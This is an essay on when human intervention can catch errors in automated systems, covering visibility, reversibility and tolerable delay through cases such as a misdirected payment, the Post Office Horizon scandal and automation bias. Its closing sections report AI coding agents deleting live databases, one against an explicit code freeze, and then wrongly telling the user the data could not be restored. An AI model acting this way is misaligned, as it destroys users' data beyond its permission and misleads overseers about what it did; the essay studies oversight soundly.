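# When human intervention can be relied on: visible errors, reversible effects and tolerable delay

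## What a human backstop is and what it relies on

Human intervention in an automated system means stopping, overriding or undoing what the system has done or is about to do. Designers and operators often say that a system that acts fast or alone is safe because a person can step in. That person is a human backstop, someone others rely on to notice and correct the system's errors before they do serious harm. A clerk who watches outgoing payments can be a backstop, and so can a doctor who checks a program's reading of a brain scan. Researchers have studied this arrangement for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production, and lawmakers now write it into law, as the European Union did for high-risk AI systems in Article 14 of its AI Act.

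The claim that a person can step in can be false, though. The person may not know that anything is wrong, or may know but be unable to act in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, which creates an illusion of control.

### The backstop and the people around it

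Gaube and colleagues separate the people who carry out a task with an AI system from the people who oversee it. One of their examples is a program that looks for bleeding in head scans. The emergency doctor who reads the program's flags and decides on treatment is doing the task. A radiologist who corrects a mistake in the program's report on a particular patient, before it harms that patient, is acting as a backstop. A clinical safety officer who studies the program's results in bulk for signs that its performance is slipping is reviewing it afterwards. Her work may lead the hospital to restrict the program or have it retrained, which helps later patients but not a patient already sent home because of a wrong report.

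One person can hold several of these roles. The same radiologist may use the tool, override it and report a pattern of errors to its developers. Oversight, as Gaube and colleagues use the term, is deliberate. An organisation has to assign people to it and train them for it, so being present is not enough to make someone a backstop.

The person who approves each action is harder to tell apart from a backstop. If no report leaves the hospital's system without a doctor's signature, that doctor is in the loop, which means that a person must approve each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches the system act and may step in. If the doctor does nothing, no reports go out when the doctor is in the loop, but all of them go out, including the wrong ones, when the doctor is on the loop.

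Most backstops work on the loop. Someone in the loop, whose approval the system waits for, can also be a backstop if others rely on her to catch errors and not only to record consent. Making the system wait doesn't ensure that she catches them, because what she notices depends on what the screen shows and how long she looks. For example, an approver who clears 300 payments in fifteen minutes (the figures are invented) has three seconds for each, which is enough time to click but hardly enough to compare two account numbers.

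### One wrong payment

An invented example of an everyday error shows what a human backstop has to do. A small company uses software that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them. At nine on Monday morning, the software misreads one digit of an account number and schedules a payment of 4,800 euros to a stranger. The company can cancel the payment until noon, when all scheduled payments go out. After that, it can ask its bank to recover the money, which takes a day and works only if the money is still in the stranger's account. The stranger will empty the account at nine on Thursday.

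At first the error does no harm, but it is hard to see. The payment list shows the supplier's name, the amount and the word "scheduled". The software copied the name from the invoice, so the line looks the same as it would if the account number were right. The first sign of trouble would be a reminder from the supplier three weeks later. If the screen also showed the name of the account's actual holder, at 9:40 the clerk on duty would see two names that do not match.

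She has noticed something but doesn't yet understand it. The supplier may have changed banks or be trading under another name, or somebody may have forged the invoice. She rings the supplier, and by 10:30 she knows that the number is wrong. An account of human oversight can easily leave out this step of working out what is wrong, but skipping it can make things worse. A clerk who responded to the supplier's reminder by just paying the invoice again would send the stranger a second 4,800 euros.

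The clerk knows what is wrong, but in this company only the finance manager can cancel a payment. She reaches him at 11:15, he agrees, and the payment is off the list by 11:20. He should also pause the software, since it may misread the next invoice in the same way. If he had been in a meeting until 12:10, the money would have gone out even though the clerk had caught the error.

How she can fix the error depends on when she finds it. Before noon, she can type the correct number. On Monday afternoon, she has to make a request to the bank and wait a day. After Thursday, she may have to sue or write the money off. Even a full refund won't undo all the harm if the supplier needed the 4,800 euros for wages that week. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on errors caused by bad design, makes the same exception when it states that an error need not lead to harm if people notice and repair it fast enough,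 apart from any harm the delay causes.

The clerk's needs also arise outside payments. According to *Why digital health fails silently*, a paper on computer systems in medical care, recovery depends on an effective signal that something is wrong, clear responsibility and authority to act, and a workable procedure for correcting the problem. The clerk's company supplied the signal by showing the account holder's name on the screen, but it gave her limited authority to act and nearly lost the money as a result.

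### The three conditions

Three things decided how Monday went.

An error is visible, in the sense that matters for a backstop, if the person able to intervene can tell that something has gone wrong. It is not enough for other people to notice. After noon, the stranger could see the error better than anyone, since an unexplained 4,800 euros had just arrived, and the supplier would eventually notice that its money was missing, but neither of them could cancel the payment.

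Reversibility is how much of an error's effect can still be undone, who can undo it, and how much money or effort that takes. In the example, the company can undo everything by itself until noon, but after that it needs the bank to help and the stranger not to act. An effect can also be reversible for one party but permanent for another, such as the supplier who could not pay wages.

Tolerable delay is how long an error can go uncorrected before its harm passes an acceptable limit. If the company sets that limit at losing the money for good, the tolerable delay is three days, from Monday at nine to Thursday at nine. This has to be compared with the response time, the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, which was two hours and twenty minutes. The company cannot use all three days, because the bank takes a day to recover the money. It has to ask the bank by Wednesday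 at nine, which is the point of no return, after which no available action prevents the serious harm.

Gaube and colleagues divide the requirements differently. For monitoring, they require that the relevant information be available, that people detect it and that they interpret it correctly. For intervention, they require that the overseer be capable of acting and that some action be feasible. The first three requirements usefully explain what visibility involves. They treat time as one of many features of the information and of the possible actions. For a backstop, time should be a separate requirement, because a clerk can meet all the others at ten past twelve and still be too late to cancel.

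### Where the idea comes from

The idea that people should judge a choice by how easily they can correct it owes much to David Collingridge, who wrote about technology policy from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. His book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem with whole technologies that he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to alter, but nobody could foresee air pollution or leaded petrol. By the time the harms were obvious, cars were everywhere.

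Collingridge's response to the dilemma of control was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Drawing on his 1980 book and its 1982 successor, Croy (1996) reports in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that Collingridge called a decision highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and when the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and cheaply. This definition already includes all three conditions of discovery, removal and speed. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, identify two related ideas from the 1980 book. Control cost is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and insensitivity to error means that people find and remedy the mistake soon and it has little effect on the final outcome. Collingridge also named features that make a technology hard to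 correct, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

Croy objects that making mistakes easy to correct costs money, which is as true of backstops as of technologies. Somebody has to pay for monitoring and the capacity to respond, and how much is worth buying depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge held that nobody can predict their frequency or severity early in a technology's life, and that one can therefore judge flexibility from the system alone, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy answers that without some prediction, the advice to stay flexible gives no guidance in a particular case, and that when a problem is pressing, a less flexible course can be just as reasonable. The payment example supports Croy on the point about surroundings. The stranger determines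 that the money disappears on Thursday, so a company that studied only its own system would not know how long it had to act.

A second source is engineering psychology, which deals with smaller and faster errors. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente (1989) argued that some human errors come from interference between the models and rules people work by, and others from the process of learning itself. Errors are therefore not random, and neither better training nor a perfect interface could remove them. They concluded that designers should concentrate on controlling the effects of errors and should support recovery from them. Their proposed interface gives operators a meaningful representation of the process they are running, so that they have a chance to recover.

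Rasmussen and Vicente were writing about people who recover from their own errors. A human backstop has a harder job because she has to catch errors she didn't make. Someone who turns the wrong valve at least knows which valve she meant to turn, but the payment clerk had to find out from the supplier what the software should have done before she could say that it had done something else.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turn these concerns into a checklist for AI systems. It lists four factors that determine how likely operators are to intervene in time, with a rough scale for each.

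| Indicator | What it records | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Time delay | How long the AI component takes to have a significant effect on the thing it controls | Order of magnitude only: seconds, minutes, hours, days |
| Observability | How well a person can understand the system's relevant inner workings | 0 (complete black box) to 5 (trivial to understand) |
| Human attention | How much monitoring an operator does when nothing seems wrong | Hours per day, or the time between checks if nobody monitors regularly |
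| Correctability | How well an operator can manage an incident | 0 (impossible to correct) to 5 (trivial to correct) |

The scale is not quite consistent about attention, which is given in hours per day in the prose but in times per day in the summary table. An hour of steady watching differs from sixty one-minute glances when an error does its damage in ten minutes, so anyone who uses the scale should say which measure they mean.

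The time delay also depends on which target the analyst treats the system as controlling. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of an AI in a chemical plant. An analyst can trace its output from a computer signal to a valve, then to the flow through the valve and the reaction downstream. They recommend repeating the analysis for several such targets. The software in the payment example changes the payment list at once, a bank balance within hours and the supplier's finances over weeks.

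Two of the indicators fit the three conditions only loosely. Observability, as they score it, concerns the inside of the AI system, yet the clerk caught her error by knowing one fact about the software's output, without any idea of how it reads invoices. Mistakes can be easy to spot in an opaque system and hard to spot in a transparent one. They score correctability as high when operators can turn the AI off without disrupting the larger system or when a backup can quickly take over. That describes a safe stop, a state in which people can leave a system without danger while they think. A safe stop helps a great deal, but it does not cover what the system did before they stopped it. The company could switch off its payment software on Monday afternoon, score the full five for correctability and still be 4,800 euros short.

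Williams and Yampolskiy also cite automated stock trading, where a system that seems normal can fail catastrophically before its operators realise anything is wrong. The payment clerk had an easier task, because she had a telling detail on her screen and most of a morning to act on it. Air traffic controllers, police officers who check a computer's match, officers watching for a nuclear attack and people who supervise AI agents also serve as backstops. Where do the three conditions hold in these jobs, and what makes them fail?

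## Visibility: whether anyone can tell that something has gone wrong

An error that is easy to undo, with months left to undo it, can still do all its harm if nobody who could act knows about it. Human intervention works as a backstop only if the error leaves a sign, the sign reaches someone able to act, and that person recognizes the error while there is still time to undo it. People often call an error visible as soon as it leaves some trace, but that meets only the first of these conditions.

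### Where the chain breaks

Some errors leave no visible sign. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes an automatic controller for intravenous drips that staff set up before heart surgery. Staff often left out one step, and nothing on the device showed whether they had assembled it correctly. They could check only by disconnecting the whole assembly. The step was still easy to forget even after its omission had contributed to an incident.

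Other errors leave signs that people see and misread. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses. The nurses noticed none of them. When wrong medication caused complications, staff blamed the patient's illness or a reaction to the drug. Barker estimated that about 51,000 such errors happened in a year, against 36 reports filed. His estimate is a rough extrapolation from a small sample, but even if it were ten times too high, fewer than one error in a hundred would have led to a report.

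Noticing a sign is therefore worth distinguishing from understanding it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this distinction in its framework for analysing power plant operators' errors, which treats the two as separate mental functions, each with its own causes of failure. *Problem detection* (Klein, Pliske and colleagues, 2004) reviewed incidents from a variety of natural settings and found that they did not fit the older account, in which small signs accumulate until somebody notices, partly because cues can be subtle and depend on context. For example, a falling pressure reading may be routine in one phase of an operation but alarming in the next.

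Woods and colleagues use the term "recovery interval" for the period after an error when it has had no effects yet or people can still reverse them. An error can have several such intervals in succession. Someone who notices it too late to prevent a small harm may still be in time to prevent a larger one, so whether the error became visible in time depends on which harm is meant.

### Transparency, explanations and logs

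A system is transparent if people can inspect how it works, explainable if it can give reasons for a particular output, and logged if it keeps a record of what it does. A system can be all three without making its errors visible. In the earlier example, the maker of the payment software could have published its code, the software could have reported that it took the account number from the bottom of the invoice, and a log could have recorded the misread digit. The clerk would still not have known that the digit was wrong, because none of this material contained the right number.

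The account holder's name helped her because it came from the bank and was not affected by the software's misreading. To recognise an error, a person needs something to compare the output with, and the comparison is only useful if the same error has not affected both.

Logs help people review a system afterwards, and explanations can help someone who already suspects a fault to find it. But a log of everything an AI agent did overnight can't prevent damage that happens before anyone reads it.

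### Slips and mistakes

Errors also differ in how easily the people who make them can catch them. A slip is a correct plan carried out wrongly, a lapse is a forgotten step, and a mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended.

Alexander gives examples of a slip and a mistake from pilots' incident reports. In the slip, a captain whose aircraft was cleared to descend to 8,000 feet meant to set that height in the altitude alert window but entered 3,000. In the mistake, a captain wary of raising the nose too early on landing waited for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet. He didn't realise that the system leaves them out if the aircraft descends too quickly, and he landed very hard.

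The first captain had 8,000 in mind, so he could notice the error by glancing at the window. The second was doing exactly what he intended, so checking his own actions would not have revealed the mistake. He could discover it only from the result, when he was already on the runway.

Laboratory studies mostly show that people catch slips more often than mistakes. In a 1984 experiment by Allwood, which Alexander summarises, sixteen people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They caught 87% of their errors of execution, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method. A 1987 database-search experiment by Rizzo and colleagues gave less consistent results. In one of its two conditions, participants missed 5% of their slips and lapses and 32% of their mistakes on unfamiliar problems. In the other, they missed 16% and 18%. They mostly recognised slips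 directly, but found mistakes on unfamiliar problems mainly because a result looked odd.

In Alexander's own analysis of 245 reported flight incidents, pilots had caught only 14% of their own slips and 19% of their own mistakes, while air traffic controllers had caught more than half of both. These figures seem to contradict the laboratory findings, probably because a pilot who enters 3,000 and corrects it two seconds later has nothing to report. Incident databases leave out such slips, so they can't show what share of all slips people catch. They do show how much flying depends on a second person when self-checking fails.

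This result is mixed for someone who oversees a machine. Like the payment clerk, she has no intention of her own to compare the output with, so even a trivial misreading can look to her like a plan carried out correctly. But she also has no attachment to the plan, which helps if the plan itself is wrong.

### Fresh eyes in the control room

That second point matters a great deal in nuclear power plants. In an emergency, operators first work out what state the plant is in and then act on that assessment. If it is wrong, they can take the right actions for the state they believe the plant is in and still make things worse. A false belief about the plant is also harder to spot than a physical slip such as using the wrong switch. Woods and colleagues report a 1987 synthesis of several studies of simulated and real nuclear emergencies, which found that when wrong assessments were discovered, it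 was mainly because other crew members brought a fresh point of view.

Woods and colleagues call the failure to revise an assessment fixation, and describe several forms of it. Some operators jump from one explanation to the next without considering the right one. Some repeat the same action or recheck the same readings although nothing changes. Others see the warning signs and explain them away. Some emergencies make fixation more likely because strong early cues point to a wrong answer and only weaker, later ones point to the right one.

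An operator can have good reasons for keeping to her first assessment. It is often reasonable when she makes it, and some later anomalies are false alarms. If she started again at every odd reading, she would never form a coherent picture. But her first assessment then biases how she interprets whatever comes next.

A backstop can supply the fresh view, but only under certain conditions. The people who corrected the assessments in these studies were crew members who knew the plant and were already involved in the emergency. A supervisor who gets a call at home has equally fresh eyes, but she first has to learn what is going on, and if she learns it from the operator's summary, she may adopt the operator's error.

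### Automation bias

A machine's output can mislead a person in the same way as an early wrong assessment. Automation bias is the tendency to accept the output despite other evidence that it is wrong. The person may not look at the other evidence, or may give it too little weight.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, so nearly half of the remaining errors were of a kind that a person checking the program is supposed to prevent. The figure does not measure how often the clinicians accepted the program's wrong answers, or whether they did worse with the program than without it.

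People can perform better with a machine's help without being any good at catching its errors. Suppose a doctor reads 90 of 100 scans correctly on her own, and a program reads 97 correctly. If she accepts whatever the program reports, her score rises from 90 to 97, but she catches none of the program's three errors. A hospital that measures only their combined accuracy will see the improvement and won't learn that she isn't catching errors.

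Warning people about the bias is unlikely to be enough. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of it. But *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that the bias affects experts as well as novices and resists training and instruction. People stopped checking because the automation was reliably right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. Bauer adds that a regulator can observe whether a company has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer would override a wrong output.

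Requiring people to form their own judgement before they see the machine's answer looks more promising. Ghanem cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced people's over-reliance on the answer. It takes longer, since the person has to do the task herself, and avoiding that was much of the reason for buying the machine. It is therefore easier to justify for a few grave decisions a day than for 300 payments.

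### Why rare errors defeat alarms

An alarm that flags suspicious cases would save people from checking everything. But if errors are rare, most of the cases flagged by even a very good alarm will contain no error.

Suppose (the figures are invented) that a system makes an error in 1 of 10,000 cases, and that an alarm sounds for 99% of the errors and 1% of the other cases. In a million cases there are 100 errors, and the alarm sounds for 99 of them. It also sounds for 9,999 of the 999,900 cases without an error. So 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100.

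In general, let *p* be the share of cases that contain an error, *s* the share of errors that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of correct cases that set it off too. The share of alarms that are real is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alarms that are real depends mostly on *f*. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% would add only one real alarm per million cases. Lowering *f* from 1% to 0.1% would make about 1 alarm in 11 real. For half of the alarms to be real, *f* would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000, the same as the error rate.

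If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, people spend about eight and a half hours for every real error they find. A clerk who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time, and her experience would teach her to do so. This goes beyond automation bias, because she is right that nearly all the alarms are false. The same arithmetic applies to face-recognition alerts when the person sought is rarely in the crowd, and to warnings of a missile attack.

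A second test can remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and people apply it only to the 10,098 cases that set off the alarm, about 98 real errors and 100 false alarms remain, so roughly half of the cases that reach a person are real errors. This only works if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If the same causes produce mistakes in both, most of the false alarms will set off the second test too.

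### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon was an accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that the British Post Office began to install in its branches in 1999. When it showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster who ran the branch responsible. It prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. In December 2019, the High Court in London ruled in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs, errors and defects in Horizon could cause such shortfalls and had done so many times. The magazine *Computer Weekly* had published seven subpostmasters' stories ten years earlier, so time pressure had little to do with the failure.

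The errors showed up as shortfalls, and people with the power to act knew about them, since subpostmasters rang the helpline and the Post Office sent investigators. But the Post Office misread the shortfalls as signs that subpostmasters had been careless or dishonest, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants had little chance of finding such evidence because they could not inspect the system. Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors, but it was no help to defendants, who couldn't see it.

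Any single shortfall was ambiguous because staff do steal and miscount, so an investigator who looked at one branch could reasonably suspect its manager. Hundreds of shortfalls in branches run by people with clean records are much harder to explain that way, but someone had to compare them and ask what they had in common. Each subpostmaster saw only one branch, and the Post Office, which could see them all, treated them as separate cases.

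*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes how organisations come to misread signs in this way. Managers filter out bad news and blame a poor safety record on careless or incompetent operators. They reassure themselves that this view is right by listing all the safety devices they have installed. Reason adds that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it. He was writing about disasters such as Chernobyl and the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, nine years before Horizon reached the branches, but his description fits Horizon too, and the paper is now among the evidence of the public inquiry into it.

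Horizon also shows a weakness in the concept of visibility. Being able to tell that something is wrong is not enough if the person able to intervene does not want to know. The Post Office had reasons not to want to know, since admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have cast doubt on its past prosecutions. A clearer screen would not have removed those reasons, so someone with no stake in the answer had to investigate.

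### Planted errors and independent checks

An organisation that relies on a reviewer to catch errors should know how many she misses, but when errors are rare it can't find out just by waiting for them to occur. If 1 case in 10,000 contains an error and she reviews 300 cases a day, she gets one about every 33 working days, and it takes about seven years for her to get fifty. Even then, nobody would know about the errors she missed that never came to light.

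One way to estimate how often a reviewer misses errors is to plant known errors in the material she checks and count how many she finds. If she misses 10 out of 50, her miss rate is about 20%. If she misses none, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, because 50 is a small sample. Ghanem recommends the method for people who check the work of AI models, both to measure their performance and to keep them alert.

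These two purposes interfere with each other. A reviewer who meets a planted error every day will probably do better than one who meets a real error every six weeks, so a short test overstates how well she will catch real errors. To keep her performance at the level it measured, the organisation has to keep planting errors for as long as it relies on her. It also needs a reliable way to remove them, so that a planted wrong payment she misses doesn't reach a stranger's account.

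A more serious limit is that people can plant only the errors they have thought of. Ghanem proposes a way to measure what this leaves out, which applies to a second program as well as to a human reviewer. Let *b* be the chance that the maker gets a given case wrong, and *t* the chance that the checker misses the error if there is one. If the two are unrelated across cases, the share of all cases in which an error gets past both is the average of *b* times the average of *t*. If the cases that are hard for the maker are also hard for the checker, more errors get through:

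share of cases with an escaped error = average(*b*) × average(*t*) + covariance(*b*, *t*).

The covariance measures how far *b* and *t* rise and fall together. Ghanem estimates the effect by comparing the checker's miss rate on the maker's own errors with her miss rate on errors planted independently. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a program gets 10% of cases wrong and a reviewer misses 20% of planted errors. From those rates, one would expect 2% of all cases to go out wrong. If she misses 60% of the program's own errors, the true figure is 6%.

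There is good evidence that makers and checkers share blind spots. Ghanem cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. Two recent preprints, not yet peer reviewed, report the same pattern among programs written by AI models. In one, taking the majority answer of three programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, taking the majority answer of five improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Using different makers therefore helps, but a buyer who treats two suppliers as two independent checks will overestimate the benefit.

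Whether a checker notices an error depends as much on what she compares the output with as on who she is. In Barker's hospital, nurses worked from medication cards, and nobody went back to the doctor's original order. A second nurse who checked each dose against the card would have caught slips in measuring it out but missed every error in the card itself. Ghanem makes a similar point about software. A test can show whether a program meets its specification, but a program that faithfully follows a wrong specification will pass.

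Organisations can also plant errors later in the process to test how investigators interpret signs that something has gone wrong. The Post Office could have set up a test branch, used a known fault in its Horizon accounting software to create a shortfall, and checked whether its investigators traced the shortfall to the software or accused the branch manager.

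## Reversibility: what can still be undone

People use "reversible" to mean three different things: that someone can restore the situation before the error, compensate the victim for a loss that remains, or stop further harm. In the payment example, cancelling the transfer before noon restores the earlier situation, while damages paid to a supplier who missed a payroll only compensate for the loss. Pausing the software stops further harm, and an assurance that operators can always switch a system off covers only this third meaning.

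The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can't spend that July anywhere else. Whether an act counts as irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly we describe it. For a backstop's purposes, an act is reversible if she can restore what the people affected care about.

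Compensation also has limits. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation or if the available remedies are inadequate. Some losses differ in kind from anything money can buy. Even a large and fair payment for the extinction of a species doesn't replace it.

### Cost, deadlines and access

Sunstein doubts that a clear line separates the reversible from the irreversible. The difference is usually how much a reversal costs. People can regrow some forests at great expense, and a company can resell its office computers at a loss. An effect can also be permanent without being serious enough to need special precautions, as with the loss of a wisdom tooth.

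The means of undoing an error can also expire. Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it to an AI agent, keeps a continuous history of each customer's live database. Customers can restore the data to any second in the past seven days, according to Replit's documentation page *Data recovery*. They can shorten this window to six hours or switch it off, and on some plans they can extend it to 28 days. If a fault corrupts some records on the first of the month and nobody notices until the ninth, a customer with the standard window could have restored them easily two days earlier but now needs a separate backup.

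Even a successful database restore can delete valid data. If a fault occurs at 2:00 p.m. and genuine orders keep arriving until 5:00, restoring the database to 1:59 removes three hours of orders. Replit warns that after such a restore, customers can go back to an even earlier point but cannot go forward again. The restore also leaves the app's code unchanged, so faulty code can damage the data again.

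Whether an error can be undone depends partly on who holds the means to undo it. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup, from the servers of Railway, its cloud provider. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the same command wiped the backups, because they sat on the same storage volume. PocketOS had no way to reverse this. According to Botcrawl, it went back to a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct customer records from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data either. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that it then did so, apparently in full. When only another company can undo the damage, a human backstop needs to know whom to call there and needs that person to answer.

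### Files, secrets, days and small steps

A 2025 fire at a South Korean government data centre shows how backups can make a loss reversible. The fire took down 96 government systems, 95 of which had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, where officials kept their working files. It lost 858 terabytes, probably for good. The other 95 systems were recoverable, but recovery was slow. On 2 October, the government was sending in more staff to speed it up, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*.

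Leaked data is the opposite problem from lost data, because too many copies exist. Undoing a leak would mean removing the information from every computer and every person's memory it has reached, and nobody could confirm that this had worked. Taking down the web page where the data appeared stops some of the spread. Any further remedy depends on whether people can make the information useless. The owner of a leaked password can do this by changing it, but a patient can't change a diagnosis. Backups don't help with leaks and can increase the risk, because data can leak from each extra copy.

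A day wrongly spent in jail combines all three meanings. If police arrest the wrong person, releasing him stops the harm, and money compensates him for part of it. He may also get back a job he lost for missing work, but nobody can return the day. Still, someone who discovers the error after two hours can spare him most of the other twenty-two. When harm builds up over time, intervention is worthwhile even if the harm already done is permanent.

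A change that is hard to reverse is hardest to recognise when it happens through small steps that are each easy to reverse. Suppose a hospital hands one more clerical task to software every month. After any one step, it could give the task back to the person who did it the month before. After three years, those people have left, their replacements never learned the work, and other departments have built their schedules around the software. No single decision made the change hard to reverse, so nobody was asked to approve that result.

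Greenhouse gases accumulate in a similar way. Sunstein discusses the American judge Richard Posner's argument that even a steady or falling rate of emissions raises the concentration in the atmosphere. Looking at each year's emissions separately would miss this. Collingridge's dilemma of control involves a similar build-up, partly because, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, a technology deployed at scale attracts businesses and political groups with an interest in keeping it. Collingridge's preference for many small units, which Genus and Stirling describe, would not have prevented the hospital's problem, because the hospital's steps were all small. The hospital needed to check from time to time whether it could still do the work without the software, and to pay to keep enough people who could.

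### What an open option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* that uncertainty about environmental costs calls for more caution towards activities whose damage is irreversible. Claude Henry reached a closely related result the same year, showing that decision-makers who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often.

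Arrow and Fisher's example, as Sunstein retells it, is a virgin redwood forest that the authorities can preserve or open to logging. Suppose (with invented figures) that logging is worth 100, and that preserving the forest will turn out to be worth either 140 or 40, with equal probability, for an average of 90. If the authorities decide today, they log, because 100 is more than 90. If they can learn the forest's true value by waiting a year, they can preserve it if it is worth 140 and otherwise log it for 100. Those outcomes average 120, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than 20.

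This extra value exists because authorities who preserve the forest now can still log it later, but those who log it now can't get it back. The value would disappear if they could restore the forest at no cost, or if they would learn nothing by waiting. Fisher later stated the conditions generally: future costs and benefits are uncertain, time may reduce the uncertainty, and at least one alternative is irreversible. The reversible alternatives then have an additional value, called the option value.

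A human backstop creates a similar option after a project has begun. Take a project, again invented, that gains 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 200 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is 60 − 80 = −20, so nobody should start it. Now suppose that if the project goes wrong, someone notices in time with probability *d* and can undo it at a total cost of 10, instead of the loss of 200. The expected value becomes

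0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × (10*d* + 200(1 − *d*)) = −20 + 76*d*.

The project breaks even when *d* is 20/76, or about 0.26. It is worth 18 on average if people notice half of the failures, and 56 if they notice all of them. When *d* is between zero and 0.26, the option to undo reduces the expected loss but doesn't make the project worth starting. When *d* is zero, the option adds nothing because nobody knows to use it.

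The share of failures that people must notice for the project to break even rises quickly as undoing them gets more expensive. If undoing a failure costs 100 instead of 10, people have to notice half of them, and at 150 they have to notice all of them. A delay that makes errors more expensive to undo therefore also means that people have to notice a larger share of them.

Someone who watches for failures may also raise false alarms and undo projects that were going well. If she does this to a good project with probability *f*, each such mistake turns a gain of 100 into the same loss of 10, and the expected value falls to −20 + 76*d* − 66*f*. With *f* at 0.1, *d* has to exceed 0.35 for the expected value to be positive.

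An average can also hide the risk of an unacceptable loss. If people notice 90% of failures, the project is worth about 48 on average, but 4% of such projects still lose the full 200. A company that runs hundreds of them can absorb those losses. If losing 200 would bankrupt the company, or if the 200 represents deaths, the average is a poor guide to whether to start.

### When waiting is irreversible too

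Sunstein argues that irreversible losses may follow from any choice, including not acting, so people cannot always keep their options open by waiting. Greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But money spent on new power plants cannot be recovered either, and a shift from fossil fuels to nuclear energy may bring irreversible harms of its own. Fisher himself wrote that it was not clear, in the abstract, whether uncertainty and irreversibility meant investing in emission cuts sooner or later. Sunstein (2003) had made a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid actions that might cause serious harm. He argued that a strong version rules out every option, because every step, "including inaction", creates some risk.

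In reply, Sunstein keeps the idea of option value but drops the assumption that nothing is lost by waiting. He argues that people should compare how likely and how large the irreversible losses are on each side, and spend more to avoid the worse ones. Waiting to learn more makes sense when little is lost by it. On climate change, he judged that the permanent losses from warming justified investing more in cutting emissions, even though that money could not be recovered.

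This seems right, but it makes the advice harder to follow. Comparing likelihoods requires estimates, and people appeal to option value because their estimates are poor. Croy's complaint about Collingridge, that advice to stay flexible gives no guidance without some prediction, applies here too.

The objection also counts against the rule "when in doubt, stop". If the payment clerk's company pauses its software for two days to investigate, it prevents further wrong payments but may leave a supplier unable to pay wages on Friday. Stopping is the cautious choice only if the payments can wait that long, which somebody should have worked out beforehand.

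### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was nine days into building an app with Replit's AI agent when it deleted the app's live database. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies.

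The error was obvious without an alarm or a second opinion, because the database was empty. Lemkin was not watching when it happened, but he found the records gone when he returned to the project, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

Lemkin needed to know that he could get the data back, and the agent misinformed him. It told him that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin wrote that Replit had been wrong and the rollback had worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. Both could be true, since the rollback was a Replit feature. SaaStr also describes the recovery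 as successful, so the deletion was not a permanent loss. However, SaaStr, Fortune and The Register don't give a count of the restored records, so it is unclear whether all of them came back.

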